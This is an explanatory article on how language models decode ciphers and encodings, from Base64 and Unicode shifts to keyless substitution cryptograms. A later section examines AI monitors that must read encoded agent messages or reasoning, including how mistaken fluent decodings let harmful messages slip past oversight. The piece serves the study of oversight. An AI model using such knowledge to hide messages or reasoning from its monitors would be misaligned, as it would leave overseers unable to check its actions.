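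These scores measure decoding only indirectly. Because the prompt required the answer alone, the model had to decode the text, solve the problem and compose the reply without writing out any intermediate work. A mistake at any of these stages could produce a wrong answer. The model may also answer correctly without decoding all of the text. When GPT-4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, it scored 95.9% with the reviews in Base64 and 94.2% with them in plain English, presumably because a few recognisable words are enough to classify a review.

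Base32 and Base58 also differ from Base64 in how they encode text, not only in how often they appear. Base32 splits the bits into groups of five instead of six and uses only capital letters and the digits 2 to 7, so "Man" becomes "JVQW4===" instead of "TWFu". Its blocks hold five bytes, so each word has five possible alignments to learn, and a single letter may be spread over three characters. The output is 60% longer than the original, compared with 33% for Base64. These differences would make Base32 somewhat harder even for a model that had seen both equally often.

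Base58, which Bitcoin addresses use, treats the whole message as one large number and rewrites it using 58 different digits. It does not divide the message into blocks, so changing one letter can alter characters throughout the output, and a familiar word has no fixed set of patterns to recall. Decoding even a short sentence requires long multiplication with very large numbers, which a model would probably fail at without written working, however many examples it had seen. Base32 is therefore the better comparison, but it only modestly supports the frequency explanation because Zhang and colleagues did not count how often either encoding appears in training text.

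### A shift of 118,784 places

One result seems to contradict the frequency explanation directly. Unicode is the standard list that gives a number to every character in the world's writing systems. The letter a, for example, is number 97. Adding any fixed amount to each character's number produces a shift cipher that runs through the whole list instead of wrapping round at z. *Why Does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) tested several leading models on such ciphers. The prompt gave the encoded message without the size of the shift and asked for only the decoded message.

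Claude 3.7 Sonnet could work out small shifts and decode them at once, but its success rate fell as the shift moved away from zero in either direction. At a shift of 118,784, however, it decoded text almost perfectly. This shift turns English letters into Byzantine musical symbols, the notation of medieval Greek church singing. The model decoded this text more reliably than text with many small shifts, even though people don't write English in these symbols.

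Each shift had only six messages, so one answer changed the score by about 17 percentage points. Small differences between shifts are therefore unreliable, but the sample size can't explain a model decoding nearly every message at such a distant shift.

This test builds on a survey in *À la recherche du sens perdu* (Erziev, 2025), which looked for unusual encodings that models understand. Erziev tried 4,342 encodings on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each amounts to a shift by a multiple of 256 (118,784 is 464 × 256), and together they cover nearly all such shifts that Unicode allows. The encoded message was always "say abracadabra". Erziev sent it once on its own and once with the plain English word "decipher" in front, and counted it as understood if the reply contained a word fewer than four edits away from "abracadabra". Some models received only part of the set because of cost or usage limits.

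| Model | Encodings tested | Understood, message alone | Understood, with "decipher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,342 | 301 | 1,299 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4,342 | 90 | 449 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4,342 | 177 | 277 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 4,342 | 93 | 144 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4,342 | 24 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 1,416 | 14 | 13 |
| o1-mini | 990 | 5 | 16 |

With the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood 30% of the encodings, more than four times as many as without it. So in many cases it could read the message but did not treat the text as a message until it was given the hint. Two of the smallest models, Phi-3.5 mini and Qwen2.5 1.5B, understood none.

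Erziev was surprised that models from the same family understood different encodings. Without the hint, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet understood 49 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. But both models understood 128, and they would have shared only about 12 if their successes were unrelated, which suggests a common cause. Some of the difference is probably chance, because each model had only one attempt at each prompt.

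These counts may overstate how many encodings a model understands. The test message, "Abracadabra", has a distinctive pattern of repeated letters that every encoding preserves, so a model might recognise the word from its pattern without being able to decode an arbitrary sentence. The result for the musical symbols is less open to this problem because it comes from six different messages.

### The account from tokenisation

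Both sources suggest that the explanation lies in how tokenizers handle rare characters. Computers store each Unicode character as one to four bytes. A tokenizer usually has a single token for a common character, but it breaks a rare one into its bytes or small groups of them. After the shift of 118,784, the letters look like this:

```
Letter   Number   After the shift   Stored as bytes
a        97       118,881           240 157 129 161
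b        98       118,882           240 157 129 162
z        122      118,906           240 157 129 186
```

The first three bytes are the same for every lowercase letter, and the last is the letter's original number plus 64. A model that ignored the repeated bytes would be left with a simple substitution cipher. Erziev compares this to text with filler between the letters, such as "a!b!r!a!", which models can also read.

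*Why Does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* checked the tokenizer that OpenAI published for GPT-4o. In a run of 30 of these symbols starting with the one for a, every symbol except the one for m becomes three tokens. The first two tokens are always the same, and the number of the third goes up by one with each letter.

Some of Erziev's other results fit this account. The smallest shifts in the survey turn English letters into characters that take two bytes, including Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic ones. Common letters in these alphabets tend to have their own tokens, which would hide the regular last byte from the model. Thirteen of the 14 models surveyed understood none of these encodings. Erziev also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on encodings that store the letter in the leading bits instead of the trailing ones, and it understood only 0.9% of them.

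But this explanation is unproven, and Erziev calls it "pure speculation". A token's number is an arbitrary label, so a model would have to learn from examples that token 95 follows token 94, as it learns the order of the alphabet. The clearest results come from Claude, whose tokenizer is secret and may not have the neat sequence found in OpenAI's.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also couldn't read the text when the shift was one place larger, even though the first three bytes stayed the same and the last byte still went up by one with each letter. GPT-4o retained some ability to read it. Claude therefore seems to have learned one specific mapping, in which the last byte is 64 above the letter, and not a general method for dropping repeated bytes. Daniel Paleka, a reader of the post, pointed out that a difference of 64 also separates capital letters from the control characters in the older ASCII standard,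 so the model may have learned the mapping there, though nobody has tested this.

The specific mapping can't be the full explanation either. Every shift in the survey is a multiple of 256, so the last byte of an encoded lowercase letter is always 64 above the original letter. If reading that byte were enough, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have understood nearly every encoding that its tokenizer splits into bytes, but it understood 30% with the hint. The leading bytes must matter too, and the account doesn't explain how.

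Models may also decode some of these encodings partly because training data contains them more often than their strange symbols suggest. Unicode includes invisible "tag" characters that copy the ASCII characters at a shift of 917,504, a multiple of 256, so training text could contain English in that form. Claude decoded only one of the encodings that store the letter in the leading bits, the one that multiplies each letter's number by 256. Programs produce the same garbled text when they read two-byte characters with the bytes in the wrong order, a common fault that leaves examples on the web. English written in musical symbols has no such obvious source, and Erziev did not count how often any of the encodings appear in training data.

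## Substitution ciphers with the key withheld

The tests so far gave the model the key, gave it examples that revealed the key, or used codes with few keys or well-known mappings. In a newspaper cryptogram, the solver sees only text enciphered with an arbitrary substitution, and has to work out the key and the plaintext together from knowledge of the language. A random key has almost certainly never appeared online, so a model can't rely on familiarity with it the way GPT-4 did with ROT13.

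Trying every key is enough to break a shift cipher but would take too long for a substitution cipher. The letter a can become any of 26 letters, b any of the remaining 25, and so on, so there are 26 × 25 × … × 1 = 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. A computer that tried a billion keys a second would need about 13 billion years to try them all. The key size is log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits, compared with log₂(25) ≈ 4.6 bits for a shift cipher.

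### How much ciphertext a solution needs

A very short cryptogram has no single answer, since "XQ" could be almost any two-letter word. In 1949 Claude Shannon described how to estimate the unicity distance, the length at which one reading stands out.

If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits of information. English letters are partly predictable from their neighbours, and a common estimate is that they carry only about 1.5 bits each. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English. There are 2^(4.7n) strings of n letters, of which about 2^(1.5n) read as English, so a random string has a chance of about 2^(−3.2n) of making sense. If decoding with a wrong key gives a more or less random string, the number of wrong keys that produce English by luck is

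2^(88.4) × 2^(−3.2n) = 2^(88.4 − 3.2n)

This falls to one when n = 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

| Letters in the message | Wrong keys expected to give English |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | about 22 million |
| 28 | fewer than 1 |
| 40 | about one in a trillion |

The figures are approximate. Many of the 22 million keys differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain, so they give the same text. Newspaper cryptograms also keep the spaces and punctuation, which reveal the length of each word and can make a shorter message solvable. But the estimate of 3.2 bits comes from running prose, and a single word is less predictable. The formula gives about 1.5 letters for a shift cipher, but the five letters of "fkhhu" can be read as either "cheer" or "jolly".

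The unicity distance says when a unique answer exists, not how hard it is to find.

### Solving one by hand

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LR2Bench*, a benchmark of puzzles, print an example that begins:

```
VYQ'O CY HGYWQV THMFQC OKB LYGUV YLBT MYW H UFJFQC.
OKB LYGUV YLBT MYW QYOKFQC.
```

These two sentences have 62 letters, well over the unicity distance. The usual first step is to count letters. Y is the most common, with ten occurrences, but the shapes of the words soon show that it doesn't stand for e, the most common letter in English.

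The word OKB occurs twice, and its first letter also follows an apostrophe in VYQ'O. "The" fits both places, since t often follows an apostrophe, as in "don't". That makes B the letter e and rules it out for Y. The letter before the apostrophe is then probably n. Y must be a vowel that can end the two-letter word CY, and o is much likelier than a. From there each word supplies letters for the next:

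| Ciphertext | Letters known so far | Reading | New letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| QYOKFQC | noth?n? | nothing | F = i, C = g |
| H | ? | a, because i is taken | H = a |
| HGYWQV | a?o?n? | around | G = r, W = u, V = d |
| MYW | ?ou | you | M = y |
| LYGUV | ?or?d | world | L = w, U = l |
| YLBT | owe? | owes | T = s |
| UFJFQC | li?ing | living | J = v |

The last word could also be "liking", because J occurs nowhere else and no other cipher letter stands for k. Only the meaning of the sentence, "Don't go around saying the world owes you a living", shows that the word is "living". Rare letters are generally the hardest to identify because few words constrain them.

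Each step here is a guess that a later word could prove wrong, whereas decoding with a known key requires no guessing. If OKB had been "she", the solver would have had to notice the contradiction and go back.

### A network trained only on cryptograms

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. If transformers could not learn to solve cryptograms at all, chatbots' failures would be little evidence about their training. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) tested whether transformers can learn to solve cryptograms by training them only on cryptograms.

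Their main network has 85 million parameters in 12 layers. It reads the whole ciphertext at once, as individual characters rather than tokens, and outputs the whole plaintext in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Before the final step, it averages its internal representations across all occurrences of each ciphertext letter, so that every X in the message is decoded as the same letter. The basic version can still decode two different ciphertext letters as the same plaintext letter. A second version prevents this by producing a complete one-to-one table of letters, which shows the key directly, but it was slightly less accurate.

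The training data came from a collection of 500,000 English quotations. The researchers kept texts of 15 to 300 characters, set aside 2.5% for testing, and encoded each training text with a random key, leaving spaces and punctuation unchanged. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

The basic network got 1.09% of characters wrong on average on test texts shorter than 128 characters, and 0.06% on longer ones. The best earlier system in the comparison got 7.68% wrong on the shorter texts. These percentages include spaces and punctuation, which the network only has to copy, so the error rate for letters alone would be somewhat higher.

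Accuracy improved with length roughly as expected from the unicity distance. Below about 30 characters, the network often made five or more errors. By about 75 characters, over 90% of its answers had at most one error, and from about 150 characters roughly 95% had none. The match with Shannon's limit of 28 letters is less close than it looks, because 30 characters of a quotation include several spaces.

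#### How many keys the network had to see

The network cannot have memorised all 26! possible keys. To test how many it needed to see in training, Shen and Smith trained copies of it on pools of between 10 and 10,000 keys, keeping the number of training examples the same, and tested each copy on new random keys. The copy trained on 1,500 keys solved the new cryptograms accurately, but the copy trained on 1,000 did not. The 1,500 keys are about 3.7 × 10⁻²⁴ of all possible keys.

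All the copies did well on their own training keys. Those that later failed on new keys reached that level faster, which suggests that they memorised those keys. The copies trained on 750 and 1,000 keys did well on new keys early in training, then lost much of that ability and only partly regained it.

The result may help explain the uneven performance of general models on shift ciphers. A network trained on ten keys sees each one far more often than a network trained on 1,500, but its training does little to favor a method that works for other keys. Web text is similar, since most of its shift-cipher examples use only three shifts. Practice with a few keys may therefore make a model good at those keys without teaching it the rule. This is an analogy, because Shen and Smith did not train on web text or vary how often individual keys appeared within a pool.

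#### What happens between the layers

To see how the network reaches its answer, the researchers applied its final decoding step to the output of each earlier layer. They also trained small classifiers to read the plaintext from those outputs. Readings from the early layers had about the right letter frequencies but few correct words, and longer stretches of correct text appeared in the later layers. In one example from the one-to-one version, the ninth layer gave "IRALINATION" and "WITPIN", and the tenth gave "IMAGINATION" and "WITHIN".

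Shen and Smith compare this to how people solve cryptograms, starting with common letters and moving on to words. The two are similar, but the network revises its whole table of letters at every layer, while a person usually settles on a few letters and builds on them. The network's success also shows that the task can be done without written trial and error.

### Learning a key from pairs of letters

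Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, gave a smaller network more help. Each prompt alternated ciphertext letters with their plaintext, and the network had to supply the plaintext for the next ciphertext letter. It had to pick up the pattern from these examples with no further training, which is called in-context learning.

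The network has 9.5 million parameters and uses the GPT-2 design, so it processes text from left to right, as a chatbot does. Its vocabulary is the 26 letters, and its training text came from web pages with spaces, digits and punctuation removed. Each of more than 250,000 prompts had its own random key, so memorizing old keys could not improve the network's results.

Once a ciphertext letter has appeared in the prompt with its translation, a program can decode it by looking it up. The researchers therefore compared the network with a lookup program and with another that also guessed unseen letters from their frequency in English. The network did slightly better than both. It also came close to them on random letters, though it needed more examples there to reach the same accuracy. This is good evidence that the network had learned to build a key from the prompt, but only modest evidence that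 it had learned anything more, since the lookup program did nearly as well.

The Vigenère results show how narrow such a method can be. A network trained on 32-letter key words decoded perfectly after seeing 32 pairs. It also succeeded with 16-letter key words, but still needed 32 pairs when 16 should have been enough. With 20-letter key words, its accuracy stayed near chance. A network that had learned to reuse the shift from 32 letters earlier would behave this way, because a 16-letter key word repeats exactly after 32 letters and a 20-letter one does not.

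Korrapati and colleagues then trained a network on key words of 4 to 32 letters. Its accuracy levelled off at about 70% even with 1,535 pairs in the prompt, while a simple program that searched for the key length reached 100%. Varied training was therefore not enough, at least for a network of this size with this much training.

### What small networks imply about general models

Shen and Smith's results show that a small transformer can learn to solve substitution ciphers if its training rewards a method that works for any key. When general models fail, it is probably because they have had little training of that kind.

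The cryptogram network also differs from chatbots in design. It receives each letter separately and has a built-in step that keeps its translations consistent, while a chatbot receives tokens of several letters and has no such step. Shen and Smith suggest that tokenization may contribute to chatbots' failures, along with their tendency to continue text in ways that resemble their training text.

Writing the answer from left to right is probably not a serious obstacle in itself. A 2023 transformer in the *ALICE* comparison wrote its answers one letter at a time and made almost no errors on texts of more than 128 characters, though its designers had first recoded the ciphertext by letter frequency to make the task easier. On shorter texts it got 10.56% of characters wrong.

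### Swapping words instead of letters

General models can be tested for the same skill without asking them to spell. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced tokens, often whole words, with other tokens. In the reversible version, "school" might become "apple" every time it appeared. In the irreversible version, each occurrence of "school" became a different random word, so there was no key to find. The prompt never explained the swaps or showed the original text.

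The models solved ordinary tasks with part of the vocabulary swapped, rather than writing out a decoded message. The tasks were judging whether film or product reviews were positive, choosing the best ending for a passage, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Each prompt contained 20 solved examples, chosen where possible to include the swapped words that appeared in the question. The researchers swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency, since models generally handle common words better than rare ones.

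A model that does better with reversible swaps than with irreversible ones must be using the consistency of the reversible swaps. The table shows this advantage in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Vocabulary swapped | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 60% | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
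| Passage endings | 30% | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Pronouns | 10% | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Fang and colleagues call the gap small but consistent across four datasets and six models. That is fair for reviews, but for the other two tasks the gap is often close to zero, and two of the 16 values are negative. Some models showed little ability to begin with. OLMo chose the right ending 26% of the time with reversible swaps, while guessing among the four options would give 25%.

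Two other models, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions and a much larger Llama with 70 billion parameters, had gaps similar to the basic Llama's. The larger model was more accurate with both kinds of swap but gained no more from consistency.

Llama 3.1 8B's gain from consistency on Amazon reviews grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50. On passage endings, the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8.

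#### Decoding or new associations?

A model can benefit from consistent swaps without decoding them. If "today" replaces "love" throughout the reviews, the model may learn from several examples that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive. It can then label a new review correctly without working out that "today" stands for "love". This would explain why the gap is most reliable for reviews, where single words often reveal the answer, and why the gap there grows with the number of examples. It explains Qwen's gain of 9.5 points on passage endings less well, although consistent swaps also preserve repetition, which could help a model match an ending to its passage.

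Fang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence with the logit lens, a method that shows which words a model's intermediate activations make most likely. They swapped 30 common words for 30 others in Amazon reviews and examined Llama 3.1 8B just before each swapped word appeared. As the prompt went on, the deeper layers came to rank the substitute above the original word. This trend did not appear when the swaps were irreversible.

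The researchers describe the evidence as promising but weak. The model came to predict "apple" where "school" would normally stand. This is a step towards learning the key, but it involves predicting the ciphertext rather than recovering the plaintext. Simple repetition could also account for part of the result, because language models tend to predict words that have just appeared. A reversible swap puts the same substitute in the prompt many times, while under irreversible swaps no substitute recurs as regularly.

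### Cryptograms given to chatbots and reasoning models

LR2Bench tests the full task. Chen and colleagues collected 100 cryptograms, half easy and half hard, that a puzzle website had published in late 2024. The prompt contained an explanation of the rules and two worked examples with other keys.

DeepSeek-R1 solved 4% of the cryptograms completely, and the other ten open models solved none. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 13% over the cryptograms and a second puzzle type, in which the solver drops letters into a grid to form a quotation. R1 decoded 59% of CipherBank's Atbash messages when given three examples of the cipher. The texts were different, but the gap is consistent with how much harder it is to find a key from ciphertext alone.

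Exact-match marking gives no credit for partly correct answers. R1 got 26% of the parts of its answers right, and the best open model not trained for reasoning got 14%. But as with the ciphers in earlier tests, a partly correct answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it, because a model can fill in "the" and other short words without having found most of the key.

The researchers read the chains of thought in 50 responses from each of two reasoning models and found that many attempts ended early. A model from Alibaba's QwQ series reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens in 15 cases and gave up with a partial answer in 26. R1's responses averaged about 10,000 tokens, and 39 of the 50 mentioned a lack of time and ended with a best guess. The researchers also found that models in the benchmark often got stuck on contradictions, repeating them instead of returning to the guesses that had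 caused them. This matters because, as the worked example above shows, one wrong word early on makes all the letters deduced from it unreliable.

These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. In August 2025, Shen and Smith gave a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5, a single cryptogram, "EHQVGHSHCF EROLE ECMLIBCN," which decodes to "Simplicity saves strength." After some prompting, GPT-5 gave the wrong answer, "Understand your limits."

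The puzzle has 23 letters, which is below the unicity distance, so more than one English plaintext may fit it, but GPT-5's answer doesn't. The ciphertext words have 10, 5 and 8 letters, while the words in GPT-5's answer have 10, 4 and 6. The first ciphertext word also has the same letter in second, sixth and eighth place, where "understand" has n, s and a, so no substitution could turn one into the other. GPT-5 produced a likely English phrase that fitted the message only loosely, much as GPT-4 did with rare shifts.

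In a second attempt with longer reasoning, GPT-5 reported after almost eight minutes that it could not solve the puzzle, which is more useful than a confident wrong answer. The small network trained on cryptograms gave "Simplicity soues strength", which has only two wrong letters. One puzzle, especially one this short, is very weak evidence of how often GPT-5 would succeed.

### An unknown key and an unnamed language

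Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *RASHID*, used substitution ciphers to study how language models learn a new language from the prompt. They made artificial languages by encoding real ones, so French became "Gerestal" and Hindi became "Manthi". The method only works if the model can't undo the cipher, so they tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could.

The test used 150 texts in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish. GPT-5.1 had to guess the language, identify the type of cipher, decode the text, and translate it into English. The main version of the prompt also included three translated examples and English meanings for many of the encoded words.

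GPT-5.1 failed at nearly every stage. It consistently misidentified the encoded French, Turkish, Hindi and Telugu as English. It often identified Polish correctly, but decoded it no better. For every language, the decoded text scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Unrelated text would score about the same. GPT-5.1 often tried to translate the supplied English meanings back into the language it had guessed, rather than decode the letters.

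Its English translations were better, averaging 36 on chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap in short runs of characters. But it scored 42 when the prompt gave the same word meanings and examples and asked only for a translation, and 61 on the original, unencoded texts. Without that help, it scored 23 when told to decipher the text and 26 when given only the encoded text with no such instruction. The translations therefore came from the word meanings and examples.

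Bafna and colleagues argue that decoding such a cipher takes expertise and a considerable amount of ciphertext. The amount of text is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because their texts are paragraphs and not knowing the language adds little to the length required. Choosing among 100 languages takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, or about two more letters if the language is as redundant as English. Their cipher also swaps vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants. In a plain 26-letter alphabet, that would leave 5! × 21! keys, or about 6 × 10²¹, a small fraction of the 26! possible without the restriction.

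The test used GPT-5.1 at its default settings, so the result doesn't show how well the model could do with more reasoning or with a program to search for the key. Some versions of the prompt also presented the text as a new language, which may have encouraged the model to translate rather than decode. The researchers reached the same conclusion with several wordings, but they were checking that their artificial languages wouldn't be decoded by accident and didn't look for the best score a model could reach.

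Shen and Smith's small network can do a version of this task. They trained it on seven European languages without labels for the languages, then tested it on 256 characters from a 17th-century book written in encoded Latin. It averaged a 2.8% error rate over 100 runs with different random keys. Its task was easier than GPT-5.1's because there were only seven possible languages, all in the same alphabet. It also had no other skills, whereas GPT-5.1 could translate all five languages when they were written normally.

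## Reading encoded messages and encoded reasoning for oversight

A monitor is a model or program that reads an AI agent's messages or reasoning to find harmful behaviour. If some of that text is in a cipher or encoding, the monitor's job has four steps:

- noticing that the text is encoded
- identifying the scheme, and the key if there is one
- decoding the text
- judging whether the content is harmful

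Most of the experiments described so far tested only decoding. The model was told that the message was in code, and in many experiments it was also given the key. A monitor has neither piece of information, so a model that scores well on those tests may still do badly at noticing encoded messages and working out how to read them.

### Where the frequency effect matters

A cipher's rarity probably matters least for noticing that text is encoded. "Jcb bpqa bqum" looks as odd as the same words in ROT13, and a program can flag both without knowing the cipher, because almost none of the words are in a dictionary. But models don't always notice. In Erziev's survey of rare encodings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood many messages only when the prompt added the word "decipher".

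For Base64, *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) gives a rule that a program can apply before any model reads the text. The program treats a text as Base64 if it is long enough and a large enough share of its characters belong to the Base64 alphabet. It then tries to decode the text and, if that works, passes on the result in place of the original. The decoding step matters because every English letter is also in the Base64 alphabet, so ordinary English can pass the character test. Even the word "time" is valid Base64, but it decodes to the byte values 182, 41 and 158, which are not readable text, so the program also has to check that the output makes sense. The rule handles only Base64, and each further encoding would need its own.

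Familiarity with a cipher matters more for identifying it than for decoding it once the rule is known. CipherBank's prompts included decoded examples, which a monitor usually doesn't have. Given these examples, DeepSeek-R1 did much worse on a newly invented cipher than on Atbash, but most of the gap closed when the prompt also described the rule.

Letter statistics can help narrow down which cipher was used, even without prior experience of it. Two letters picked at random from a long English text are the same about 6.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% if all 26 letters were equally common. A substitution cipher changes which letters are common but not how uneven the counts are, so the figure stays the same. A Vigenère cipher with a long key word lowers it towards 3.8%, so a program can often tell the two apart if the message is long enough for the counts to be reliable.

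The evidence for a frequency effect is strongest when the model has to decode directly. In tests by Prabhakar and colleagues, GPT-4 depended less on how common a shift was when it wrote out its steps. A monitor that has to answer at once, to save time or money, loses this advantage.

The monitor needs only the plaintext to judge a message, so how common the cipher is doesn't directly affect the judgment. But if the decoding is wrong, the monitor judges text that differs from the original message.

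### Why a fluent wrong reading is worse than an admitted failure

A monitor that relies on a model's wrong decoding can raise an alarm about a harmless message. In one example from McCoy and colleagues, the message in rot-12 was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The opposite error, decoding a harmful message as a harmless one, is harder to discover because people are unlikely to investigate a message that looks ordinary. It may also be more common. When a model is unsure of the ciphertext, it tends to produce probable text, which is usually harmless. Models also make the most errors on the details that would make a message alarming, such as a name or an account number. That this error may be more common is an inference from the kinds of errors in earlier tests, which did not count how often a misreading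 hid something harmful.

Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 encoded messages, ten of them harmful, and fails to decode 20% of each kind. If it reports every failure, a person or a program has to check 200 messages, two of them harmful. This is a lot of work, but it finds the harmful ones. If the monitor instead produces a fluent sentence for each message it fails to decode, the two harmful messages pass as ordinary ones. Its records show 1,000 messages read and no failures, so its operators have no reason to suspect a problem and can't tell which 200 to check again.

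Asking a model how sure it is may not help detect decoding errors, since GPT-4 gave the easiest difficulty rating to messages it had just decoded wrongly. GPT-5 reported that it could not solve a cryptogram, but only after giving a confident wrong answer.

### Checking an answer by encoding it again

A program can catch these errors with little computation if it has the scheme and key the model was supposed to use. It encodes the model's answer and compares the result with the encoded message. With a fixed key, a shift or substitution cipher gives each plaintext its own ciphertext, so only the correct answer will reproduce the encoded message.

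GPT-4's misreading of a sentence in rot-8 fails this check at the first word, "Say". Adding 8 to s (18) gives 26, which wraps round to 0, or a. Adding 8 to a (0) gives 8, or i, and adding 8 to y (24) gives 32, which wraps round to 6, or g. So "Say" becomes "Aig", but the message begins with "Jcb". The correct word, "But", does become "Jcb". The table shows the whole answer:

| Word received | GPT-4's reading | The reading encoded in rot-8 | Match |
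|---|---|---|---|
| Jcb | Say | Aig | no |
| bpqa | what | epib | no |
| bqum, | you, | gwc, | no |
| bpmzm | think | bpqvs | no |
| uig | and | ivl | no |
| itaw | then | bpmv | no |
| jm | be | jm | yes |
| ivwbpmz | silent. | aqtmvb. | no |
| zmiawv. | | | no |

GPT-4 got one word right, "be", and left out the last word altogether.

Re-encoding the decoded text and comparing it with the original message catches small errors just as reliably as large ones. A reader would probably have accepted GPT-4's "own" in place of "owl", but "own" becomes "bja" in ROT13, and the encoded message had "bjy".

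A program should do the encoding, because models are worse at writing ciphers than at reading them. GPT-4's accuracy at encoding in ROT13 was 21% for ordinary sentences and 11% for the least likely ones. In a moderately unlikely sentence, it wrote "governance" as "tbinapr", which decodes to "govance". *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* reports a similar error by GPT-4o at a shift of 6. The model correctly decoded the phrase "good deeds bring joy" but, when it had to encode it, wrote "muut jkkjy hxotm puze" instead of "muuj jkkjy hxotm pue". A model that checked its decoding by re-encoding the result could therefore reject a correct answer.

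#### When the key is unknown

If a message uses a substitution cipher with an unknown key, a program can still test whether any key is consistent with a proposed decoding. Each ciphertext letter must always stand for the same plaintext letter, and different ciphertext letters must stand for different plaintext letters. GPT-4's rot-8 answer breaks this rule within four letters, because it decodes b as y when it reads "Jcb" as "Say" and as w when it reads "bpqa" as "what".

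Both tests also reveal mistakes in print. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a study of when AI agents use tools, includes decoding among its tasks and gives an example of each type. For "NWTPYE" with a shift of 11, the paper gives the answer "CIPHER", but "CIPHER" encodes as "NTASPC", and the correct answer is "CLIENT". Another example gives "HELLO" as the plaintext of "KFPQA" in a substitution cipher. This is impossible because the cipher would encode both L's as the same letter, not as P and Q. These may be slips in the write-up that did not affect the experiment. If they were also in the answer key, a model that decoded correctly would have lost marks.

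#### Limits of the check

Passing the check is weaker evidence of a correct decoding when the model also chose the key. For example, "fkhhu" decodes to "cheer" with one shift and "jolly" with another, and re-encoding either word with its own shift gives "fkhhu" again. For a substitution cipher with an unknown key, many wrong answers can fit if the message is shorter than the unicity distance, which is about 28 letters in English.

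A correct answer can fail the check because the program may follow a slightly different convention from the sender. For example, a program that used the standard Vigenère cipher would reject correct readings of CipherBank's version, which counts spaces. Capital letters, line breaks and missing equals signs in Base64 can also cause false mismatches. It is safest to assume that a message that fails the check still needs reading.

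A program that can encode a message can usually decode it too, so when the monitor knows the scheme and the key, it is simplest to have the program decode the message from the start. Using the program to check a model's work is most useful when the model has already given an answer, or when it claims to have identified the cipher.

### Trying all 25 shifts

For a shift cipher, a program doesn't need the key, because it can try every shift and keep the result that looks most like English. These are some of the results for the first two words of the rot-8 message:

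| Shift tried | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Iba aopz |
| 7 | Cvu uijt |
| 8 | But this |
| 9 | Ats sghr |
| 13 | Wpo ocdn |
| 25 | Kdc cqrb |

A person sees at once which row is English. A program can count how many words are in a dictionary, or it can add up a score for the letters:

score(k) = log f(p₁) + log f(p₂) + … + log f(pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the letters after undoing a shift of k, and f is each letter's frequency in English. Common letters such as e and t score higher than rare ones such as j and z, and the shift with the highest total score is the best guess. A message of 1,000 letters takes 25,000 subtractions, which a computer finishes in a small fraction of a second.

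The program can often guess the shift even faster by assuming that the most common letter in the message stands for e, the most common letter in English. In the rot-8 message, the most common letter is m, which occurs six times among 38 letters. Numbering the alphabet from a = 0, m is 12 and e is 4, so the guessed shift is 12 − 4 = 8. This is less reliable than trying every shift, because e is not always the most common letter in a short text.

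The program does the same work for rot-8 as for ROT13, so the frequency effect disappears. If a very short message has several plausible readings, the program can report them all and leave the choice to a person.

#### Why this does not extend to unknown schemes

Trying every key works here because someone has already identified the scheme as a shift cipher, which has only 25 keys. A substitution cipher has far too many keys to try them all. A program can still solve one by starting with a random key, swapping two of its letters, and keeping the swap if the decoded text looks more like English. After many swaps, this usually finds the key if the text is long enough. But it works only for substitution ciphers, so it would fail on Base64, which has no key.

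When the scheme is unknown, a program can only try the schemes its programmers thought of. It can't try every possibility, as it can with the 25 shifts of a shift cipher, because people can always invent another rule. CipherBank, for example, includes rules its creators invented. The test for success also assumes that the plaintext is English. If the message is a password or a string of random characters, the correct decoding looks no better than the wrong ones.

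### Hidden addresses in malicious scripts

Security analysts have a similar problem with malicious scripts, small programs that often contain encoded web addresses and file names. Analysts want to recover these details to help find other infected computers. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can recover them by reading a script without running it.

Two security experts worked through the benchmark's 634 real scripts by hand and recorded the 2,580 addresses and file names that a reader could recover from the text alone. Of these, 858 were in plain view. A program with a fixed list of common operations, such as joining pieces of text or decoding Base64, could recover another 492, or 29% of the rest. The remaining 1,230 depended on logic specific to the script. These results show the limits of a fixed list in practice, although the researchers used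 the program to grade difficulty, not to recover as much as possible.

The table shows the percentage of items that three of the ten models found. Qwen3-8B is a small open model from Alibaba, and the other two are commercial models from Google and OpenAI.

| What recovery requires | Items | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in plain view | 858 | 66.9 | 89.4 | 91.7 |
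| Rearranging pieces of text once | 230 | 27.8 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
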